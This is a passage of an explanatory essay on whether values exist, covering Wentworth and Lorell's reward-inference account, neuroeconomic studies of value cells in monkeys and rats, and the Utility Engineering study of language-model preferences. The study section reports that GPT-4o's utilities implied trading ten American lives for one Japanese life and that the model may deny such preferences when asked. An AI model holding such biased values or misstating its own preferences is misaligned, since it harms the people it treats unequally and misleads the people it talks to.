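This assumption rules out the avoider, but it doesn't work well for people whose mistakes aren't random. Each packet the smoker buys would make us more confident that he wants to smoke, even if he is making the same mistake every day.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because nobody can learn them from observation alone. They argue that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. These shared assumptions explain how we understand one another, but some of them could be mistaken.

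Wentworth, who uses "values" as a placeholder, gives an example where the goal is easier to identify. He imagines writing a utility function into a robot by hand. We might ascribe different goals to the robot depending on whether we describe it as atoms, circuits or a program, but he thinks "the utility function I wrote into the robot" still refers to one definite thing.

Suppose the robot also has a bug that makes it always choose the worst option. Its behaviour would suggest the opposite of the function that Wentworth wrote, but he could open the file and check. He could also use the file to predict what the robot would do once he fixed the bug, so the file is more than a record of his intentions. But if no part of the program ever read the file, it would be odd to call its contents the robot's goal.

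Nobody wrote a utility function into the smoker. In reply to Wentworth, another researcher compared human values to a fraction that approximates pi. We might use 22/7 because it is simpler or 355/113 because it is more accurate, but neither is the one true approximation. The comparison would fail if something in the smoker's brain played the same role as the robot's file.

### Coherent answers from language models

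*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claimed that large language models, the kind of program behind a chatbot, acquire coherent values during training, even though nobody writes a utility function into them. It also claimed that larger models have more coherent values. The researchers tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 500 possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. For each pair of outcomes, they asked a model which it preferred and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders.

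The answers varied, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. These utilities predicted answers that the researchers hadn't used to calculate them, and did so better for larger models.

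Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle. Random choices would have produced cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's pattern, in which the utility of a gamble equals the expected utility of its outcomes. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was close to the expected utility of the individual candidates winning.

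These results are good evidence that the answers weren't random. But our thermostat's choices are perfectly consistent too, and a model that had the opposite utilities and always chose the worst option would have given the same answers. So whether the models have values depends on more than consistency.

One doubt is whether the questions put to a system mean anything. An older online essay, *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, notes that we could make someone choose between a button labelled "a mile is heavier than an hour" and one labelled with the reverse, but her choice wouldn't show that the question was meaningful. It is similarly unclear what would count as a language model receiving a kayak. Consistent answers don't remove the doubt, because she might rank many abstract things by weight without contradicting herself, even though they have no weight.

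Mazeika and colleagues also found signs of the utilities outside these forced choices. When they asked open questions, such as which painting in a certain museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately for larger models. These results make it less likely that the forced choices created the pattern, though the models were still only answering questions and never had to give anything up.

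Another doubt is that a model's choice can depend on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the money to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They think that always answering "A" expresses indifference, so they average over the two orders, and they point out that the utilities then fit the model's other answers much better.

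But a habit of answering "A" unless the other option is much better would produce the same answers, and averaging over the order would remove its effect too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the habit could belong to the planner rather than the reward function. Which reading is right makes little difference here, since on both the model values the money and the car about equally. But averaging over the order wouldn't remove a habit of choosing whichever option sounds more charitable, and the researchers would mistake that habit for a value.

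The same problem affects their most troubling results. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues say that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly, and they treat the utilities as the better guide to its values. The utilities do summarise many more answers than one denial. But to show that the denial misrepresents the model's values, they would have to explain why the model gives it, just as we would need to know why a woman who says she values her garden never goes into it before concluding that she doesn't value it.

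It is also unclear whose values the answers express. The researchers had a Llama model answer as various American politicians and calculated utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13. One model can therefore produce very different utilities depending on whom it is asked to play. The utilities it gives when it isn't asked to play anyone might be its own, or might belong to a character it learned to play in training.

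If that character also determined what the model did when it used a computer or spent someone's money, there might be no practical difference between the two. We could test this by checking whether the utilities predict what a model does during a long task. Mazeika and colleagues asked models their questions in the middle of software engineering work, and the utilities hardly changed, but the models still only had to answer "A" or "B".

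## Whether the brain contains a quantity that is value

Many neuroeconomists think the smoker chooses between options using a quantity in his brain that represents how much each is worth to him, similar to the file in Wentworth's robot. Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham had already suggested in the eighteenth century that people choose by computing and comparing subjective values, according to WashU Medicine.

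Economists have usually claimed only that people behave as if they maximise utility. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared people who maximise utility to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he understood geometry, whether or not he does. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv argued that neuroeconomists had mistaken this "as if" theory for a description of the brain and treated a hypothesis as an axiom.

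The step needs evidence because a curve relating money to value may fit one set of choices without corresponding to anything in the brain. In an old puzzle, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each further toss doubles the prize and halves the chance of winning it, so each adds 50 cents to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli explained this by supposing that extra money matters less the more we win. But Hayden and Niv report that a value curve flat enough to explain people's reluctance makes wrong predictions about their other choices.

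### What a drop of water is worth

Subjective value has no unit of its own, so experimenters measure it by how much of one good a subject will exchange for another. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) gives the example of a customer who is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate ice cream and two of vanilla. The two servings are equal in value to her, and we can measure the value of both in scoops of vanilla.

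A monkey can't say that it is indifferent, but it can choose many times. Suppose we offer it one drop of water or several drops of Kool-Aid. It takes the Kool-Aid in 10 per cent of trials when there are two drops, 25 per cent when there are three, 75 per cent when there are five and 90 per cent when there are six. It would choose each equally often at about four drops, so

value of 1 drop of water = value of 4 drops of Kool-Aid

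If value grows in proportion to amount, two drops of water are worth eight of Kool-Aid. The monkey should then usually choose the two drops of water over seven drops of Kool-Aid, but take the Kool-Aid if there are nine.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between amounts of different drinks. The monkeys saw the two offers on either side of a screen and chose by moving their eyes. One monkey valued a drop of water about as much as four drops of Kool-Aid. Of 931 cells, 505 (54 per cent) fired differently depending on what was on offer.

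Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of cell among them. Offer value cells followed the value of one of the two juices, whether or not the monkey took it. Chosen value cells followed the value of whatever it took, and taste cells showed only which juice that was. With water worth four drops of Kool-Aid, they would track the following quantities, with values in drops of Kool-Aid:

| Offer | Offer value (water) | Offer value (Kool-Aid) | Chosen value | Taste |
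|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 water or 3 Kool-Aid | 4 | 3 | 4 | water |
| 1 water or 6 Kool-Aid | 4 | 6 | 6 | Kool-Aid |
| 2 water or 6 Kool-Aid | 8 | 6 | 8 | water |

These variables explained the activity better than many others tested, such as the total value of both offers. The activity didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so the cells weren't simply preparing a movement.

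In later experiments, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that orbitofrontal cells also followed the value implied by that exchange. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a page from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, describes monkeys choosing between bundles of two juices. Single cells responded similarly to bundles that a monkey liked equally, even though the amounts of juice differed. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded that the main function of the orbitofrontal cortex is to compute what goods are and what they are worth. If so, something in the brain physically realizes value, and we know roughly where it is.

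### Why a correlation isn't enough

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values, but they doubt that it normally does so to make choices. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that also covers food, water and free time. That number must not depend on what else is on offer.

The main complaint about the recordings is that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. O'Doherty (2014), in *The problem with value*, lists several things that a supposed value cell might be responding to instead: which outcome is coming, the information a picture gives about that outcome, bodily reactions such as a faster heartbeat, movements such as licking, or how far the picture stands out and holds the animal's attention. Good juice affects all of these. Wallis and Rich (2011), in *Challenges of Interpreting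 Frontal Neurons during Value-Based Decision-Making*, add that rewards affect brain activity so widely that many signals correlate with them without playing a direct part in the decision.

A cell that only identifies juices can seem to track value. Suppose a cell responds to each of three juices with a different, arbitrary strength. There are six possible orders of strength. The response rises with the monkey's preference in one order and falls with it in another, so a third of such cells would seem to track value by chance. Hayden and Niv point out that some orbitofrontal cells fire more for better options and others fire less, while most show no relation to value.

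This explains Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's results less convincingly, because they varied the amounts as well as the juices. An arbitrary response to the taste of water wouldn't make a cell fire equally for one drop of water and four drops of Kool-Aid. Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test, which is to show a monkey a new combination of two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice and see whether the cells respond as they do to one picture that promises 0.2 ml. The test would be fair even if a monkey cares less about each extra drop, since the total is 0.2 ml either way. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had tried it.

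Hayden and Niv also doubt that the cells give each option a value of its own. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These cells seem to record which option the monkey prefers, and value was supposed to explain that preference. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found cells that responded to a juice in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the earlier result by adaptation. Because cells can fire only so fast, they adjust over some 10 or 20 trials to the range of values on offer, so the same reward can produce a stronger response when the range is smaller. Hayden and Niv know of this explanation, but think that a code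 for relative preference is simpler.

Hayden and Niv's deepest objection applies to any possible recording of brain activity. Suppose the activity of some cells tracked an animal's preferences perfectly. To show that the cells carried value and not just preference, we would need a case in which the two diverged. But we measure value only by preference, so it isn't clear how we would recognise such a case. Psychologists can make people prefer a snack by drawing their attention to it, without changing the snack, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex then changes too. Hayden and Niv count this against the value theory, but a defender can say that the snack has become more valuable to those people.

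Physicists could once check thermometers only against other thermometers, but some kinds agreed closely. Methods of measuring value agree less well. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, then put a higher price on the unlikely one. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that we construct our preferences when someone asks, rather than looking them up. In *The hierarchical construction of value* (2021), O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya also think that we construct value when we make a decision, but on their account, weighing up an option's features does give us an overall value.

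### Choosing without values

Values would be hard to do without if there were no other way to choose between unlike things. But there are many others. A woman looking for a flat could compare two at a time and take whichever wins on more counts:

| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a woman choosing between three flats compares them two at a time on price, size and location, and prefers the one that is better on two of the three. A beats B on price and size, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on size and location. She has a preference in every pair without giving any flat a score, and no set of scores could reproduce her choices, because she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which people compare options feature by feature in this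 way instead of assessing each option as a whole.

Bees choose a new home without any bee calculating the value of each site. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to a swarm, such as size and exposure to wind. A scout assesses only three or four of these features, and does so poorly, then advertises the site if it seems good enough. Her signal attracts other bees, which attract more, until one site wins. Someone who recorded only the scouts' signals would find that they correlated weakly with the value of the sites, and might conclude that the swarm had computed that value.

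An animal could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In one kind of reinforcement learning, a program becomes more likely to repeat an action that turned out better than expected. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The program may end up giving them strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third. It has learned to choose as well as possible, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

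An experiment that Stefano Palminteri and colleagues published in 2015 suggests that people learn partly in this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing option, which had been the right choice in its pair. Hayden and Niv think that no one who had learned the options' values would do this. But someone who had stored each option's value relative to the other option in its pair might, so the result counts against values on a single fixed scale but not against every kind of stored value.

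### A map of the task

In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) favour the view that orbitofrontal cells exist to represent the structure of a task, including facts the animal can't currently see, rather than to compute value. This representation would help to predict value, among other things.

In one of their experiments, rats smelled two sequences of odours in turn. The odours and rewards in the middle of the two sequences were the same, so a rat could know which sequence it was in only by remembering how it had begun. The orbitofrontal cells still distinguished the two. Value can't explain this, because it was the same in both. In another of the group's experiments, value was a prominent part of the activity, and the researchers could separate it from the rat's position in the sequence. So the cells track something other than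 value, but they may well track value too.

### Silencing the cells and stimulating them

Researchers have to interfere with the cells to find out whether they affect choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues did this in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, using six rats that had learned to choose between pellets of different flavours. Pictures on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets on offer. The rats had been given a virus that allowed green light to silence cells in the middle part of their orbitofrontal cortex. In half the trials, a green laser was on from before the offer appeared until the rat touched a screen. In control sessions, the laser's cable was blocked so that no light reached the brain.

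If these cells supply the value of each flavour, a rat without them should take the larger number of pellets and be indifferent at one pellet to one. But the average indifference point was about 1.65 pellets to one whether the laser was on or off, and the test would have detected a change of about a tenth. Among the 31 pairs of sessions in which the rats had clearer preferences, it was 2.03 with the laser off and 2.04 with it on. The laser did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a different task, so it was working. Gardner's group had already found that silencing the outer part of the region made no difference to these choices.

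Silencing the outer part did affect choices when something had changed. Rats that eat their fill of one pellet before a session normally choose differently afterward, but Zhou and colleagues report that silencing disrupted this shift. With the region silenced, rats also took longer to settle on a preference between pellets they hadn't seen together before. The region may help a rat work out what it wants now and be unnecessary once the answer is familiar.

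Other evidence suggests that choice does depend on this region. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed part of it, along with a deeper region connected to it, to choose. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that silencing the region disrupted choices between juices, but that nearby areas for smell may have been involved. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai write that people with damage to the region were more likely than healthy people to choose one food over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. They also warn that the region in rodents may not correspond closely to the one in primates.

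In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory stimulated the cells in monkeys, in an experiment that relied on the cells' adaptation to the range of values. Suppose that offers of juice A vary in value from 0 to 10 during a session and those of juice B from 0 to 4, and that each juice's cells fire 10 more spikes a second at the top of its range than at the bottom. One extra spike a second then represents 1 unit of A's value but only 0.4 units of B's. A weak current that adds one spike a second to both kinds of cell should therefore make A more attractive relative to B by 0.6 units.

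In 96 sessions with two monkeys, a current of 50 microamps shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range, as predicted. In 33 cases the researchers ran two consecutive sessions with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the ranges, and the bias tended to change with them. Currents of 100 microamps or more made choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison between offers without changing their values.

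The effect of the ranges is the best evidence that these cells carry something like a scale of value. If the current had merely distracted the monkeys or made them look to one side, we would not expect the bias to depend on how much juice they had been offered in other trials. But WashU Medicine goes too far in saying that these values are necessary for choosing. Stimulating the cells could change a choice even if the animal didn't need them to choose. Gardner's results in rats suggest that an animal can make a familiar choice without these cells, and both results could be right.

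Neither side has changed its position. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) assumes that orbitofrontal cells represent the values of offers, but says that nobody knows where the brain computes them. These cells respond less to a food as a monkey eats its fill of it, and Rolls et al. (2025), in *Reward-specific satiety and motivation*, still interpret this as a fall in the food's value.

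### One realizer, several or none

Neuroscientists might find a single quantity in the brain that ranks juice, money and company on one scale and passes the test with the two pictures. They might also find that changing this quantity always changes the choice. If familiar choices depended on it too, the brain would realize value in the economist's sense, and the mentalists would be right that preferences cause choices.

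They might instead find that one process works out what an option is worth at the moment and another repeats preferences that the animal learned earlier. The experiments on pre-fed rats are tentative evidence for this. The two processes would sometimes give different values for the same option, so "value" would need to be split into two terms, as "mass" was. This currently seems the most likely outcome, because it would explain both why stimulation shifts choices and why well-trained rats can choose without the region.

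It could also turn out that people choose much as a swarm does, through many partial comparisons and no overall score. Economists could still use utility to predict what people buy, but if a theorist had stipulated that "value" names a single quantity in the brain that determines choices, the word would not refer to anything.

Even if she had named something, it might not be what the smoker means by his values. Hayden and Niv note that value, as neuroeconomists use the word, covers wanting but not liking. A cell that fired strongly whenever he saw a packet of cigarettes would help explain why he buys them, but he already knew that he wanted them. He also wishes he didn't want them, and no one has yet looked for that kind of wish in experiments where monkeys choose between juices.

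## Values as something inferred from reward

The smoker might learn something about his values from how he feels when he lights a cigarette and when he turns one down. In 2024 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell proposed that everyone learns about their values this way. On their account, the brain treats its own reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust, as evidence about what the person values.

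### Learning about one's values

People often say that they were wrong about what they valued, as the lawyer did about her partnership. They are describing a belief about their own values that they have since given up. Wentworth and Lorell think that because this way of talking comes so naturally to us, something in our heads must work like beliefs about values.

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish between learning and learning about something. A rat that presses a lever more often after getting food has learned, but its habit needn't represent anything. An astronomer who corrects her estimate of a comet's position is learning about the comet, because she has a representation of it and changes the representation to fit. They claim that people have a representation of their own values and correct it in the same way.

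The astronomer's evidence is light from the comet. It is harder to say what evidence we could have about values, since facts about how the world is don't seem to tell us how it should be. Wentworth and Lorell's answer is reward. Their example is a man who eats escamoles for the first time:

- He enjoys them, so he raises his estimate of how much he values them.
- Someone tells him that they are ant larvae. He imagines them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate.
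- Someone else tells him that they are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate again, although he feels no new pleasure.
- Later he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whatever his values were. He partly reverses the second change.

### Explaining away

Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose the man's disgust has two possible causes, a built-in aversion to insects and a real objection to eating larvae. Each has a probability of 0.3, they are independent, either is enough to cause disgust, and nothing else causes it. Before he tastes anything, the probability that he will feel disgust is

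1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

Once he feels it, the probability that he really objects to eating larvae rises to

0.3 / 0.51 = 0.59

If he then learns that he has the built-in aversion, the probability falls back to 0.3. The aversion would have disgusted him anyway, so his disgust no longer tells him anything about his values. It hasn't become evidence that he likes larvae, and he is simply back where he started. If the aversion caused disgust only half the time, the disgust would still count for something, and the probability would be

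0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

The calculation assumes that the aversion isn't itself one of his values, and one reader asked how he could know that. Another imagined a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but avoids doing it because he doesn't endorse it. Wentworth and Lorell's side answered that the sadist can trace his pleasure to a built-in response and so become less confident that he values hurting people. He might do that, but only if he has already decided that the built-in response isn't a value. He can use the arithmetic to work out how far to change his mind only after he has sorted the causes of his rewards into values and other things.

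### The picture on the screen

Wentworth and Lorell soon conceded that people could reason as though they had values without having any. Similarly, a program could be built to believe it lives inside a simple computer simulation when it is actually connected to a webcam. It would try to work out where the objects in the simulation were, even though there weren't any.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* tries to explain what beliefs about values refer to. Its example is a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. A computer generated the video, so no squirgle exists. Viewers can still predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, or discover a scratch they hadn't noticed. Assuming a single object also makes the images much easier to predict and to describe briefly. Harry Potter is similar, since readers can learn things about him from books and films although there is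 no such boy. The paper treats values the same way, with the stream of rewards in place of the video.

On this account, a person's values are real to the extent that we can describe her rewards more briefly by supposing that a consistent valuation produced them. This is close to Dennett's standard for real patterns. Suppose a woman tries ten sandwich fillings on each of ten kinds of bread, and we record how much she enjoys each of the 100 sandwiches. If her enjoyment is always the sum of a score for the filling and a score for the bread, 20 scores can replace the 100 records. If her enjoyment follows no pattern, we have to keep all 100, and "how much she values cheese" doesn't refer to anything.

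*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* admits that people's rewards might not compress in this way, in which case someone who denied that we have values would be entirely correct. In *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025), Wentworth compares this to a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. If hens often pecked each other in circles, no hen would be third and his wish wouldn't make sense. Hens do form an order with few exceptions, which is enough for his wish to make sense. Wentworth says that his model of values can also be tested, but neither essay reports a test on anyone's actual rewards.

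One reader objected that Harry Potter has an author. If our rewards have one too, it is presumably evolution, which built the brain that produces them. Wentworth replied by distinguishing the Harry in J. K. Rowling's head from the Harry in the books. The two might differ a little, and what evolution "intended" might differ a great deal from what our rewards show. He thinks our values are what our rewards show, which corresponds to the Harry in the books.

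### Three ways to correspond to something

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who writes about how the brain works, thought the essay conflated three claims: that a concept corresponds to something in the physical world, that it corresponds to something in another realm, such as mathematics or the world of the Harry Potter books, and that it only helps us predict what we will see, hear and feel. He said the essay's argument supports the claim about prediction, but its comparison with Harry Potter suggests the claim about another realm, and the word "real" in its title suggests the claim about the physical world.

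Wentworth agreed that values are useful for prediction and that complete knowledge of the physical world might not settle everything about them. He added that we can always invent a world in which such a concept corresponds to something. If we use an unobserved quantity to predict what we see, we can imagine that the quantity exists in that world and generates what we see.

But if we can always do this, saying that values exist in a fictional world adds nothing to saying that they help us predict rewards. There is also no answer to what Harry ate on a day that no book describes. If our values are like him, there may be no answer to what we value in situations on which our rewards have no bearing, though the essay doesn't draw this conclusion.

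### Changed values and changed beliefs

Richard Kennaway, who read the first essay, thought that people don't discover their values. He had never eaten escamoles, and said that trying them would teach him only what they were like to eat. If he liked them, he thought, asking whether he had always liked them would be like asking whether an unheard falling tree makes a sound. He thought that when a man gives up what he lived for as a teenager, his values have changed, and saw no need to suppose that a deeper value had stayed the same.

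One reader replied that a person may already have a way of revising his values that would nearly always lead him to like escamoles if he tried them. Kennaway could accept this as a fact about himself and still deny that he valued escamoles before he tasted them.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* has a better reply, which is to look back at the earlier pictures. If a viewer notices a feathery patch on the squirgle and earlier pictures show it too, only her beliefs have changed, but if they show the squirgle without it, the squirgle has changed. Likewise, the essay says that people's values change when they grow old or have children, because their rewards change. A man who thinks he values power, and then finds that he hates stepping on people to get it, was wrong about his values if he would have hated it all along.

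This gives the lawyer a way to tell whether her values changed or she was mistaken about her partnership. If the work itself pleased her at thirty but no longer did at thirty-eight, her values changed. If it never pleased her and she enjoyed only her family's admiration, she was mistaken. But the man who would always have hated stepping on people may never have tried it before, in which case his earlier rewards can't show that he would have hated it. As one reader noted, it isn't obvious what makes it true that someone would have felt or wanted something.

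Sometimes it is also unclear which description of the rewards is shorter. Rats that are low on salt enjoy a salty taste they would normally find unpleasant. We could say their values change, but another reader preferred to say they always value keeping their bodies in balance. By the essay's standard, that reader is probably right, because one rule covers every switch. Otherwise we would have to record a change of values each time the rats ran low on salt.

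In *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, Wentworth predicts that "I thought I valued it, but I didn't really" is typically true, and that "I used to value it, but now I don't" is less often true. He concedes that asking people won't test this, because most don't keep track of the difference between a mistake about their values and a change in them.

Byrnes doubts that there is one set of values for people to discover. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he points out that when someone reflects on her desires, she may come to like a new way of reflecting, which changes how she reflects afterwards. The values she ends up with might depend on where she began, or she might keep cycling through the same values without settling on any.

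### A corrupted signal

If the left half of the television suddenly turned blue, viewers would think the set had broken, not that half the squirgle had become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell say that people treat a drug rush the same way. People know that drugs interfere with rewards, so they don't conclude from the rush that their values have suddenly changed.

One reader thought that nothing could justify this distinction. Suppose a woman loves singing, but it feels meaningless when she is ill. She could say that she still values singing and the illness is disturbing her rewards, or that what she values is singing while healthy. Both descriptions fit all her rewards. If the television were showing a real object, someone could check whether half of it had turned blue. A generated picture has no object behind it to check, so the reader thought that two people who disagreed could never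 settle the matter.

The reader added that people do disagree in this way. Some are horrified by the idea of a machine that would give them wonderful experiences while they lost touch with the world, while others would happily enter it as long as they forgot they had done so.

Byrnes offered another explanation of why people call some rewards corrupted. Some people find a drug appealing but dislike the idea of being someone who takes it, and they tend to say that the drug is interfering with them. Others like both the drug and the idea of taking it, and just say that the drug is wonderful. Byrnes also described someone whose allergy pill makes him sleepy. At first he blames the pill for getting in the way of his work, but later, without having learned anything new about the pill, he gives up on work and says that he wants to sleep.

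Wentworth thought most of this fitted his own account. If something feels good but the idea of pursuing it feels bad, the brain has a clue that one of the two signals is misleading, but it can't tell from that clue which one. For example, a man might dislike seeing himself as a singer because his friends mock singing.

### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth's main answer to the reader was that useful quantities are often not fully determined by the facts. His example was a model of a gas in which the only facts are the velocities of the particles. Each velocity has three components, such as how fast the particle is moving north, east and up. In the model, every component comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance proportional to the temperature T. T is a latent variable, a quantity that explains the observations in the model but is not itself observed.

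We can estimate T by squaring the components and averaging the results. With n components, the uncertainty of the estimate, as a fraction of T, is about

√(2/n)

With 100 components, the uncertainty is 14 per cent, so an estimate of 300 kelvin could easily be wrong by 40. A small glass of air has about 10²² components, which reduces the uncertainty to about 1 part in 10¹¹, or a few billionths of a degree. Some uncertainty always remains, even though there is nothing left to observe in this model. That doesn't make temperature useless, and Wentworth thinks values are undetermined in the same harmless way.

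The comparison is weaker when there are few data. Suppose two people look at the same gas, and one expects a temperature of 200 and the other 400. Each gives their expectation as much weight as 50 measured components. If they then measure 100 components, which point to 300, their estimates are

(50 × 200 + 100 × 300) / 150 = 267

(50 × 400 + 100 × 300) / 150 = 333

After 10²² components they would agree almost perfectly. A person receives many rewards in her life, but few of them bear on whether she would want to live in an experience machine. On a question like that, people's initial expectations could matter more than anything they have felt.

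More data might not help determine what the singer values. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities. "Illness disturbs her rewards" and "she values singing while healthy" can give the same probability to every reward she will ever have. If so, and her husband starts out thinking the first is nine times as likely as the second, while her sister thinks the second is four times as likely as the first, observing her rewards will not change either ratio. Velocity data can distinguish between two temperatures because different temperatures make different velocities likely. Wentworth's gas shows that a useful quantity can be slightly undetermined, but the reader was asking about a choice between hypotheses that the data may not affect.

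Wentworth and Lorell could reply that one description is shorter. If food, friends and gardening also feel meaningless when she is ill, "illness dulls her rewards" covers all of them, whereas the alternative has to add "while healthy" to each thing she values. This is a good reason to say she still values singing. Comparing length helps less with the experience machine, where neither side's description is obviously simpler.

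Wentworth accepts that two people with similar rewards might reach different conclusions about the machine because they began with different assumptions. He thinks those assumptions must be built into their bodies somehow. A physiologist might one day find them, which would explain why the two people disagree but wouldn't show that either was right.

### Whether a latent variable has to exist

Psychologists face a similar question about intelligence and personality, which they infer from tests and model as latent variables. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that anyone who interprets these models consistently must hold that the latent variables exist.

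Borsboom (2006) contrasts latent variables with summaries. If we add up a woman's scores on ten tests, the scores determine the total, so the total can't have caused them. Psychologists often summarise personality questionnaires with weighted totals called principal components. Borsboom says that if the "Big Five" personality traits are only such components, they can't cause anyone's answers. They could do so only if they were something else, such as latent variables. In *Latent variables*, Borsboom (2009) makes a related complaint about the "true score", roughly the average someone would get if she could take the same test many times. He calls it an operationalist concept, like Bridgman's lengths, and thinks it doesn't adequately represent what the test is supposed to measure.

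Temperature can be defined from the particles' velocities or inferred from them. If we define it as the particles' average energy, the velocities determine it exactly, but it only summarises them. In Wentworth's model, temperature explains the velocities, so they leave some uncertainty about it.

Wentworth and Lorell seem to want values to be both fictional and explanatory. When the man explains away his disgust, he treats his values as one of its possible causes. But computer code, not the squirgle, caused the pictures on the television. If his values are fictional in the same sense, they can't have caused his disgust.

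They could answer that the brain only models values as causes, and that the model is useful even if it is false. Researchers disagree about whether this is consistent. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, reports that Hood argued in 2013, against Borsboom and his colleagues, that someone can choose a model of this kind without being committed to the existence of what it posits. If Hood is right, the man can go on reasoning as he does. But when the lawyer says that she never valued the partnership, her statement may be true only within the model, as "Harry Potter has a scar" is true only within the stories.

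Borsboom and colleagues also warn against applying these models to one person. Differences in ability may explain why Ines scores higher than Jonas on a test, even if no single thing in Ines causes her answers. To draw conclusions about Ines, researchers have to model what goes on in her. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. In his 2017 reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Wentworth and Lorell's account concerns the rewards of one brain over time, so the success of personality tests given to thousands of people wouldn't support it.

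### Acting against one's values

In the introduction to his *Valence* series (2023), Byrnes proposes that a single signal in the brain, which he calls valence, determines whether the brain keeps a thought or drops it and looks for another. If it occurs to you that you could open the window, and the valence is positive, the thought stays and may lead you to do it. Negative valence makes the brain drop the thought. Innate drives sometimes set the signal directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise the brain relies on a guess that it has learned from experience.

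Byrnes thinks it should feel almost tautological that we do something if and only if it has positive valence. On this view, a man who dreads the dentist but goes anyway must have found something about going appealing, if only the thought of getting it over with. Byrnes allows that the brain may contain no signal that works this way. So he stipulates how valence is connected with action and separately claims that something in the brain fits the description, much as Carnap recommended.

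He doesn't define "values" this way. In *Valence & Normativity*, he says he would find out someone's values by asking them and writing down the answer, and that the question of what values are seems to him mostly an argument about definitions. He expects people's stated values to differ from what they do, even when they are sincere. When a smoker says he is going to quit, the thought he acts on is mainly about saying so and how it will sound, whereas when he lights a cigarette, he is thinking about the cigarette.

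Byrnes and Wentworth compared their theories in 2025, in the discussion of *What Is the Alignment Problem?* Byrnes asked which part of Wentworth's model was connected to decisions. He said there should be a part for which it is nearly a tautology that people act when it gives a high score, and he took this to be what Wentworth called the value function. In Byrnes's own theory, the value function is in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while our model of the world is in the cortex. That model may include a picture of the value function, but the picture is separate from the function itself, just as a woman's mental picture of her arm is separate from her arm.

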